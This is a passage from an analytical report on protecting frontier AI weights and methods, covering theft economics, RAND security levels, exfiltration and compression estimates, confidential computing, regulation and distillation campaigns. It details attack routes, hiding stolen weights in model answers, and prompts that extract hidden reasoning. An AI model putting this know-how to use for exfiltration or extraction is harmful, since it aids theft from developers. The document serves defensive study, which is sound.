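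He also expected that if American laboratories could keep their methods secret, their advantage would grow until it was equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By his estimate, US limits on chip sales raised the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories only about threefold. He added that current models would run out of text to learn from, and that whoever solved this problem would have an advantage that more chips could not replace.

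A state can use stolen weights at once, whereas it has to complete a training run before it can use a stolen method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept this, although they studied how to protect methods and had reason to stress their value. Small states and criminal groups lack the means to train a leading model, so they would want weights, while China could use both weights and methods.

The months-gained formula allows a rough comparison for a state that can use both. Larger training runs multiply effective computing power about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, on top of the roughly threefold gain from better methods, for a combined factor of 15. Methods that save a thief a factor of three in computing power are then worth log 3 / log 15 of a year, or about five months of progress at the frontier. A factor of ten is worth about ten months, and a factor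 of 100 about twenty. The thief has to subtract the time it takes to train a model with the new methods, which is likely to be longer than the time it takes to set up a stolen one.

If secret methods are worth a factor of three, stealing them is worth about as much as stealing a public model for hacking. If they are worth a factor of 100, stealing them is worth more than anything in the table. The true figure depends largely on how soon a rival would have found the methods anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They mention DeepSeek, whose models came close to leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, at least partly because of better algorithms. A laboratory that can do this has less need to steal methods, although it could make excellent use of any it stole.

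Aschenbrenner expected the gap between closed and open models to widen considerably unless the secrets leaked, and he predicted that crucial ones would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and the gap is still a matter of months. A leak would explain this, but so would independent discovery, research that Chinese laboratories publish themselves, or training on the outputs of American models. No one can tell from the size of the gap which of these happened.

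On his reasoning, the case for guarding weights gets stronger as models get better at research. He worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just as such models began to improve one another at growing speed. China could then start the same process even if it had been far behind. He also thought that the security needed to protect weights would take years to build, so companies had to start long before they had a model worth that much protection.

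### Less time for safety

A developer with a lead over its rivals can delay a release without falling behind, using the time to test the model, fix its faults or warn people who need to prepare. If a rival steals its newest model, the lead (*G* months in the formula) shrinks to roughly the time the rival needs to set up the copy (*D*).

Aschenbrenner argues that with a lead of one to two years over its rival, the United States could spend an extra six months on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, as the systems were becoming dangerous. He expects both countries to rush ahead and skip precautions if the lead is only one to two months.

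The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview shows that developers sometimes use a lead in this way. The defenders who found those 10,000 vulnerabilities had about five months before a comparable model was free to download. A theft in April would have shortened that period, perhaps without anyone noticing. A developer may keep taking its time because it doesn't know that a thief is catching up, or hurry needlessly because it wrongly suspects a theft.

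The argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety, but commercial pressure may prevent that even if nothing is stolen. An American company usually has American competitors close behind. If they are two months behind, protecting its weights from China does not give it a year to work on safety. Theft could even slow the race a little, since a company that expects to lose its best model has less reason to pay for a better one. But this would be a poor way to improve safety, because someone the developer cannot monitor would then have the model.

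Others reply that the United States would stay ahead after a theft because it can build and improve models faster. Aschenbrenner answers that China may be able to build data centres and power plants faster. So far the United States has the advantage in computing power, with 72% of the world's total since 2022 against China's 10%, so American companies could run far more copies of the same model. That advantage would do more to protect a lead in research or business than to protect a power station from a few hundred copies of a good hacking model.

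### Espionage as a part of deterrence

Some strategists think that some spying between great powers would make the AI race safer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a balance they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state saw that a rival was close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate every other country, it would sabotage the project. Because all sides know this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

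Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list espionage as the mildest measure a state can take against a rival's AI project. Spies find out what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable. Hackers or insiders can then covertly sabotage its training, and if that fails, the state can escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They also call on governments to keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

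Critics such as Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI projects for deterrence to work. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but a breakthrough in training methods may leave no trace that an outsider could find. A state that misreads the signs might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. The spying could itself start a crisis, because a hacker who breaks into a training cluster to watch it could also wreck it, and the victim cannot tell which the hacker intends.

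Theft of weights makes it harder for rival states to keep each other in check by threatening sabotage. Sabotage can delay a model that is still in training, but once a finished model has been copied, destroying the data centre that produced it doesn't disable the copies. On the other hand, a state that can steal its rival's model has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres, since it can catch up at much lower risk. Whether that would calm the rivalry depends on how the victim responds when it discovers the theft.

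Good security also has a drawback in this scheme. If a company shut out every foreign spy, its government's rivals would know less about the project and might assume the worst. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's balance needs states to be able to look into one another's projects, but it is difficult to let a spy read the records of a training run without also letting them copy the trained model.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most to improve AI security. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important measure, though it was not among their top choices for value for money. Such a strategy needs a threat that the government would actually carry out in response to espionage, and states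 have long spied on one another without going to war over it. The government also has to identify the thief, and the owner of a copied file may not know it was copied.

### Why agreements would need secure weights

States that wanted to limit dangerous AI by treaty would have to check each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China, for example, could do so. In much of their plan, inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and verify that nobody was using them for a training run above an agreed size.

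A state could get around such a limit by stealing weights. It would have the finished model without having done any forbidden training, and its chip records would show no violation. A country that kept to the limit would also have to worry about thieves from countries that had never signed.

An agreement could cover the use of models as well as their training, for instance by requiring approval before anyone deploys a new model. Inspectors would then need to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, and suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre with sufficiently strong security and monitoring that building closely. A single copy outside would defeat the monitoring, since it could run on suitable chips anywhere. Published weights would create the same problem, so such a treaty would have to restrict open releases of the models it covered.

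Inspection also creates new opportunities for theft. To confirm that a data centre did what its operator declared, inspectors might rerun part of the work elsewhere, which would require the operator to hand over code and data. To test a rival's model, they need some access to it. A government that expected to lose its best model this way would refuse to let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart propose data centres that both sides trust, and chips with a sealed area that runs only programs both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets. They warn that existing chips may not withstand a determined state, and they list protecting weights among the measures that need an early start.

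Secure weights might, for a time, make a treaty unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart write that if export controls and very strong security kept the United States well ahead, its government could control the most advanced AI through domestic law without fear that others were building the same thing. This would require a larger lead than the United States has now. A Chinese model available for download is three months behind the best American ones, so a law that slowed American developers by half a year would leave them behind even if nobody stole anything.

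## How weights could be taken and what it takes to protect them

A thief who wants a closed model's weights has to reach a machine that holds them, get past the access controls, and move several terabytes out before anyone notices. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is still the standard guide to how this could happen, and later work has kept its vocabulary, especially its five security levels. The guide dates from 2024, before AI models could carry out long attacks by themselves, so it may understate what attackers can do now.

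RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists, and searched public records for real attacks. They found 38 routes to a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories. Most had already worked against some real system. The researchers included a few others because experts thought they would soon appear, or because several experts knew of cases that never became public.

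### The routes to the weights

Software flaws let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. In the simplest case, the software's maker has published a fix but the company has not installed it. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the maker does not yet know about. A skilled criminal may find one, but the best-equipped states can find many and use the same flaw in many operations. Each additional break-in then costs them little, regardless of the flaw's market price. Attackers can also exploit faults in the system that decides who may log in, including faults that someone planted there.

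An attacker who can log in as an employee may not need to exploit a software flaw. People get tricked into giving away passwords, choose passwords that are easy to guess, or leave digital keys where outsiders can find them. Attackers can then use one account to gain the permissions of another. They can also avoid the main defences if the company has misconfigured a server or forgotten about a less protected copy of the weights.

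Insiders already have some of the access that outsiders would have to steal. A foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. It can also pressure the company as a whole, or gain access through an arrangement that the company approves. The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk but disagreed about many of the more exotic methods.

Supply-chain attacks start with a supplier. AI companies use code and equipment made by others, and they share information with contractors. In 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, though nobody took any weights.

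Physical access ranges from leaving a small device in an office to an armed break-in or a military takeover of the data centre. RAND separately lists methods that collect information from a distance or from isolated machines, such as wiretapping and analysing the signals that electronic equipment gives off. The experts' opinions on these methods varied widely.

Some ways of stealing weights exist only because the target is an AI system. Attackers can exploit flaws in machine-learning software or write prompts that cause a server to run their code. Two other methods, extraction and distillation, use the model's answers. Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible these AI-specific attacks were.

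A company cannot make up for weak defenses against one kind of attack by spending more on defenses against another. Careful hiring does not stop a zero-day exploit, for example, and a bribed administrator can steal the weights even if the software is perfect.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND divides attackers into five classes by what a single operation can draw on, such as money, skill, staff and existing access. Each class can do everything the class below it can. The security levels correspond to these classes, so a system reaches SL3 if it can probably stop attackers in the third class.

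| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Regular software updates, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a record of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central storage, approval by several people, restricted ways of using the weights |
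| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much the attacking state cares about the target. The most capable countries can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they can mount only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares one of these to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with skills years ahead of published knowledge and up to $1 billion to spend.

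The higher levels also need more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND assumes that a state may already have a way through any one layer that the defender does not know about. The layers help only if a single failure does not open several at once, as it might if the same administrator controlled them all.

To decide which measures belonged at which level, the researchers asked the experts to score how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route against an average technology company. The experts judged eight routes to be probably beyond the three weaker classes but open to states. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may never have considered these routes.

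The scores are rough averages, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The question is hard to settle because such operations are secret. Many of the national security experts said the public never learns of the vast majority of them. RAND also assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working covertly. A company whose own government might openly send officers to seize its weights would have a much harder task.

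### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND's urgent recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. Most other defences depend on this, because a company cannot guard a copy it has lost track of. Some companies had not done this by May 2025, when Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and models, that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights.

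A company that sells access to its model has to load many copies of the weights onto large numbers of chips, many of them in data centres that belong to other firms. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) argue in *CloakLM* that this makes inference riskier than training. During training, the weights keep changing and stay in a few closely managed clusters. Once the model is in service, the finished weights remain in memory for long periods on hardware that the developer cannot inspect.

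Reducing the number of people with access to the weights limits how many a foreign service could recruit or impersonate. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or impossible. A company can avoid part of the dispute by giving staff a restricted interface that lets them run or adjust the model but not copy the weights. Researchers who study the model's internals still need more direct access, and so do the programs that train it.

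### Approval by two people

From SL3 upwards, sensitive actions need the consent of more than one person, so neither an employee acting alone nor a hacker with one stolen account can copy the weights. The draft SL5 standard applies this rule to access to rooms as well as computers, and also requires strict staff vetting.

The two-person rule fails if the two people cooperate, or if the second approves requests without reading them. It also does not stop an attacker who takes control of the machine that holds the weights and reads them without making a request. To protect against that, a company needs a defence that still works after the break-in.

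### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, so limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them slows down a thief who has broken in and gives the company more time to detect the theft. Ideally, the company enforces this limit with hardware that a hacker cannot reprogram.

A limit on outgoing data cannot be lower than what customers need. Suppose a service generates a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes of text per token. It sends out about 4 terabytes a day, the size of a model with 2 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each. A limit on the total would therefore allow a thief to take the whole model in a day if nobody inspected the data.

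If the company does check that its outgoing traffic looks like answers, the thief has to hide the weights among them. A leak hidden in 1% of the traffic carries 40 gigabytes a day:

4,000 GB ÷ 40 GB per day = 100 days

If the thief can first compress the file 16-fold, to 250 gigabytes, the leak takes a little over 6 days, which gives the defender less time to catch it. If the defender has a 1% chance of catching the thief each day, a 100-day leak would succeed about 37% of the time and a 6-day leak about 94% of the time.

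Limiting each server separately protects the weights much better. If 1,000 groups of machines shared the work in the example, each would need to send only 4 gigabytes a day. A thief inside one group who hid data in 1% of its output would need about 17 years to steal even the compressed file. This advantage disappears if the thief controls a point that all the groups' traffic passes through, or can move the weights freely inside the network, so the company has to limit internal transfers too.

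RAND's experts argued heatedly about this defence. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others thought it both ineffective and harmful. It does nothing to stop a person who walks out with a hard drive. Companies also have legitimate reasons to move weights between data centres, and a thief could exploit each exception to the limit.

### How small a stolen file can get

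The calculation depends on how far a thief can compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this. Developers already compress models to make them run faster, but usually by no more than a factor of four, because the compressed version has to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training.

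In their scenario, the attacker has already broken into a server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has to send them out hidden in the answers to fake customer accounts. The number of days this takes is

*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the model's size in bits, and *c* is the fraction that remains after compression. *E* is the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* is the number of fake accounts, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 fake accounts among 100 million users, and a hidden share of up to a tenth. With the highest of these values and 32-fold compression, their formula gives the following times.

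| What an average user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The text-only leak is slower than the one in the earlier example because it uses only 0.02% of the traffic, a fiftieth of the earlier share. Brown and colleagues write that compression shortens the theft from months to days, but that is too pessimistic for a text-only service. Images, speech and video help the thief at least as much as compression does. A company could generate them on separate machines, so that the servers with the language model send out only text.

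The formula assumes a constant 0.1% chance of detection per day, however active the attacker is. At that rate, the uncompressed text-only theft would almost certainly fail, and the compressed one would succeed about 83% of the time. The formula also leaves out the work of compression, which the attacker would have to do on the hacked machines, using computing power that the owner might notice is missing.

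To test the compression itself, Brown and colleagues grouped the weights and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns, then repeated this on the remaining error. They repaired the result with further training and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. A small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 56.5% before compression and 54.9% after being compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and repaired. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. With a leading conventional method, the score at that size was only 23.5%. At 0.58 bits, the new method's score fell to 48.4%.

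A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits and to 48.5% at about 1.5. Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the loss, but the experiment doesn't show that more training would have fixed it. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they based that figure on comparing the compressed weights with the originals and never tested whether the compressed model still worked.

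These models are tiny compared with a frontier model, so 16-fold compression has not been established at that scale. Developers have also already done some of the compression themselves. A model like Kimi K3, which is stored at 4 bits per parameter, would shrink only fourfold if compressed to 1 bit.

One of three defences that Brown and colleagues then tried was to train the model so that its weights followed fewer patterns and were harder to compress, but this made the compressed file only 3–10% larger. Another was to keep transforming the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker can undo much of these transformations with standard mathematics. The researchers recovered one layer with little computation by fitting it into a smaller model, but recovering a whole model proved much harder.

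The most successful method tested was a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and the full record survived further training of the model. The tests did not include deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark also cannot stop a theft. It can show the owner which copy leaked, but only if the owner can examine the stolen weights, which an intelligence service running them in secret would not allow.

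### Encryption during use

Encrypting the weights on disk and in transit protects them from someone who steals a drive or taps a cable. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and a thief can try to steal them then. Confidential computing reduces this risk. The hardware creates a sealed area in which only approved programs run, and it encrypts data on the way in and out. The data centre's owner and other customers on the same equipment should then be unable to read the weights.

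The technique has gaps. Jain and colleagues explain that the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's memory inside the sealed area, because decrypting them for every calculation would take too long. Access rules protect them there, but an attacker who can connect instruments to the chip might still read them. The protection also ends wherever a machine in the chain does not support it. The technique slows the model's answers by roughly 10–20%, and Jain and colleagues say most inference still runs without it.

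CloakLM, a system by Jain and colleagues, scatters the weights around the chip's memory, so that a thief who copies the raw contents gets the pieces without the layout needed to reassemble them. It causes little slowdown and needs no new hardware. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and an attacker who controls the server's operating system can still find the layout.

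Confidential computing was one of the few subjects on which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed. In 2024 they saw it as the natural next step, though it was not yet ready for general use. Two years later, the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it the fourth most important priority in AI security, which suggests that much of the work was still unfinished.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

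Banks keep cryptographic keys in devices that can use a key but not release it. RAND recommends developing something similar for AI models. The device would take in questions and return answers, but no command from an administrator or a hacker could make it export the weights. Stealing a password or bribing an engineer would then achieve much less.

A key is a few hundred digits long, however, while a frontier model fills many chips that constantly exchange data. The protection would have to cover every chip and the links between them, and withstand an attacker with a laboratory and plenty of time. The device would also have to check combinations of commands, since an attacker might extract the weights by combining several permitted operations. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues write that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor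 for part of their protection, and chip makers generally do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

New security features take years to design into a chip, so AI companies have to ask for them long before they need them. A tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth in importance among the priorities Gekker and colleagues collected. Even a perfect module would not stop others from copying the model's answers.

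### Isolated facilities and the SL5 standard

At SL5, a company keeps the weights only on networks with no outside connection, except where it has to serve customers. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is working out what this would require. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists AI company decision-makers, data-centre operators and chip suppliers among the group's participants. The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though this does not commit either company to adopting it.

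The standard describes an isolated network for developing, training and using models internally. It contains smaller "weight enclaves", and everything that reads the weights directly has to run in one of them, using only code that the company has tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to hold even if every other defence fails, and anything too big to send within that limit has to travel on encrypted drives. The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against stray signals and double doors that let in one person at a time.

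Isolation removes the attacks that need an internet connection, but RAND lists access to isolated networks as one of its 38 routes. It also lists Iran's nuclear programme among the well-defended targets that attackers have breached. Training data and software still have to come in from outside, and either could carry an attack. The standard requires companies to screen incoming data, but according to the standard, no known screening method is reliable against a sophisticated opponent. It also leaves open whether companies can vet their staff well enough without the government, and whether any long-distance link would be safe from a state.

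If the links between data centres are unsafe, companies may be unable to train one model across several sites, or may need couriers to carry drives between them every day. Selling access to a model securely is harder still. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and a year later Thiergart asked whether a company could offer inference at SL5. The draft standard avoids this problem by focusing on models that a company uses internally to automate its research, which are also the models a state would gain most from stealing.

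These measures protect only the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's scale to training methods and identify 44 ways those methods could leak. Their main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people know all of it. This interferes with daily work more than locking up the weights does, and the companies also want their engineers to exchange ideas quickly.

### The time and cost of reaching SL5

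RAND suggested in 2024 that the defences needed against the most capable states might take five years, or until 2029, to develop and install. The task force aims to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to make it possible to switch to it within six months of a decision. The first draft therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

The date may be too late. The standard notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and says that companies approaching that point need SL5 most. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said she wanted the necessary infrastructure within one or two years and thought the work was already about three years behind. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

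Much of the burden would be slower work. Thiergart said that the extreme separation of information usual in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much for AI companies, and that their engineers would not move to remote data centres. The measures that would most disrupt productivity and culture were also the most controversial among RAND's experts. A company that adopted them alone could fall behind its competitors, while the whole country would benefit from preventing a theft, so the company has a reason to wait. Thiergart suggested that the government offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations in return for better security. RAND thinks companies will probably also need help from the national security agencies to reach full SL5.

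### Where the companies stand

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to the summary in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, told the Financial Times that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3".

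Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, since outsiders cannot check who has access to a server or how well an alarm works, but it does not settle whether the company could stop a state. By Faisal's account, Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days from the threats its safeguards are meant to handle. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that standard and that it is investing heavily to reach it.

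Anthropic's own account and the outside reviews agree that the company falls short of SL4. They may also disagree less about SL3 than it appears, since RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated" insiders from the attackers it claims to stop, so whether it meets SL3 depends partly on how many employees count as sophisticated.

Public documents explain little about individual controls. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said these included two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. It did not publish the size of the limits. Doing so might have helped an attacker, but it would also have let outsiders estimate how long it would take to copy the weights out. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND security levels based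 on what a model can do, up to SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models and do not show what level Google has reached.

Thiergart's estimate from May 2025 was similar to the latest one. She thought most leading companies were between finishing SL2 and securely reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 measures and others much further behind. Two informal estimates by different people are weak evidence that security has not improved in eighteen months. The levels also become harder to reach over time, because RAND defines them by the attackers they stop and attackers now have AI models to help them. A company could therefore improve its defences every month and remain at SL3. For instance, Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that in September 2026 participants in a bug-hunting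 programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT.

### What California and the European Union require

Neither of the main laws on frontier models requires a particular level of security. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The developer decides what the framework promises, so a company that promises little can comply with weak security.

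SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a company discovered that an intelligence service had copied its model and used it quietly, this rule would not require the company to report the theft.

The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet that requirement. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing, which is roughly the group RAND assigns to SL3. Under the code, they should also keep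 a register of where their weights are, encrypt the weights, restrict the interfaces that reach them and test the defences. They should report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

The code exempts a model from these security measures once an open-weight model surpasses it. If open models stay three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, a company could drop these measures for most of its models within a year of releasing them.

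## Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is the training of one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. It lets a rival copy much of what a closed model does even if the model's weights are secure. Companies and the US government have published far more about distillation than about any theft of weights.

### From prompts to a trained student

The imitator starts with a pre-trained student model, either its own or an open-weight one. The student mostly improves at the kinds of task in the prompts, so the imitator chooses tasks that the teacher does well and the student does badly, such as finding a bug in a large program. It can write the prompts itself, have a model produce thousands of variations, or reuse questions from its own customers.

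Next, it sends each prompt to the teacher, often several times, and discards refusals, duplicates and mistakes. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do most of this filtering by checking the final number or running the code, so the student may learn from better answers than the teacher gives on average. Essays and advice are harder to filter because a person or another model has to judge them.

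The training itself works like pre-training. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the error is

*L* = − Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *q* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The sum covers every token in the answer. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the error, and one assigned 0.9 adds 0.11. Training lowers the total, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

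### What the answers leave out

Someone who holds the teacher's weights can train the student on a more informative error:

*L* = − Σₜ Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

The inner sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *p* is the probability the teacher gave *v* at that point in the answer. Suppose the teacher is completing a diagnosis and gives 60% to "flu", 30% to "cold" and 10% to "allergy". An imitator with the weights can read all three numbers at once. A customer sees only one word per answer, and would have to ask about a hundred times to measure the 10% to within about three percentage points. Averaged over enough answers, the two errors are equal, so the student can in principle learn the same thing from text, but it needs many more answers.

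Some APIs used to give customers probabilities as well as text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used probabilities from OpenAI's API to calculate the last layer of two small models for less than $20. The method steals actual weights through ordinary API access, but only from the last layer, and OpenAI and Google restricted the features that made it possible.

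The student also learns little about questions that nobody asked the teacher. It remains a different model, with its own size and gaps in knowledge. The imitator often misses the teacher's reasoning as well. Many current models write long working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Imitators want these notes most because they contain the steps behind the final answer. Anthropic normally gives customers only a summary of the notes, according to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the company's findings. Some imitators still got the notes by disguising the request as a different kind of task.

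### Anthropic's February 2026 report

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The token counts in the table assume 2,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.3 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
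| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 7 billion | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 26 billion | Coding by agents, use of tools |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but its prompts were well designed to produce training data. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces a chain of thought without access to Claude's hidden one. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Moonshot AI later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

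Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A single request also looks harmless. Anthropic's example asks for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning, and it becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

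Anthropic said it had high confidence in who was responsible. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot AI's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's product plans. The account data is private, so outsiders cannot check these findings, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. An article in Just Security reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek, telling a US House committee that the company's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

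In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to two US senators that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, an average of about one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. No human customer would keep up that pace, though a company's automated software might.

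### Why a small share of the training data can matter

If the three companies' 16 million exchanges in the February report averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek, one of the three, used to train its V3 model, according to its technical report. Conversations with coding agents can be much longer, and at 20,000 tokens per exchange the share would be about 2%. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would also come to about 2% at 2,000 tokens each.

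The share of training data that comes from another model is a poor measure of that model's influence, because a model learns different things at different stages. Pre-training gives it language and general knowledge. Post-training takes far fewer examples and teaches it to use that knowledge, for example to work through a problem or keep to a plan. In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek describes fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples written with R1. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude would be about 16 times as many.

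Some answers are also more useful for training than their length suggests. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. If the teacher is the grader, its answer may be a single number that reflects its judgement of a whole page of the student's work. The teacher can also invent the tasks. Anthropic reports that some campaigns sought tens of thousands of unique tasks for this kind of training.

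The small volume weakens Anthropic's argument that distillation at scale needs advanced chips and so strengthens the case for controlling them. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so one pass through 32 billion tokens would take about 0.2% as much compute as pre-training V3 did. The victim's chips generate the teacher's answers. An imitator still needs many chips of its own for pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning, and chip controls can slow those stages.

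### The September 2026 advisory

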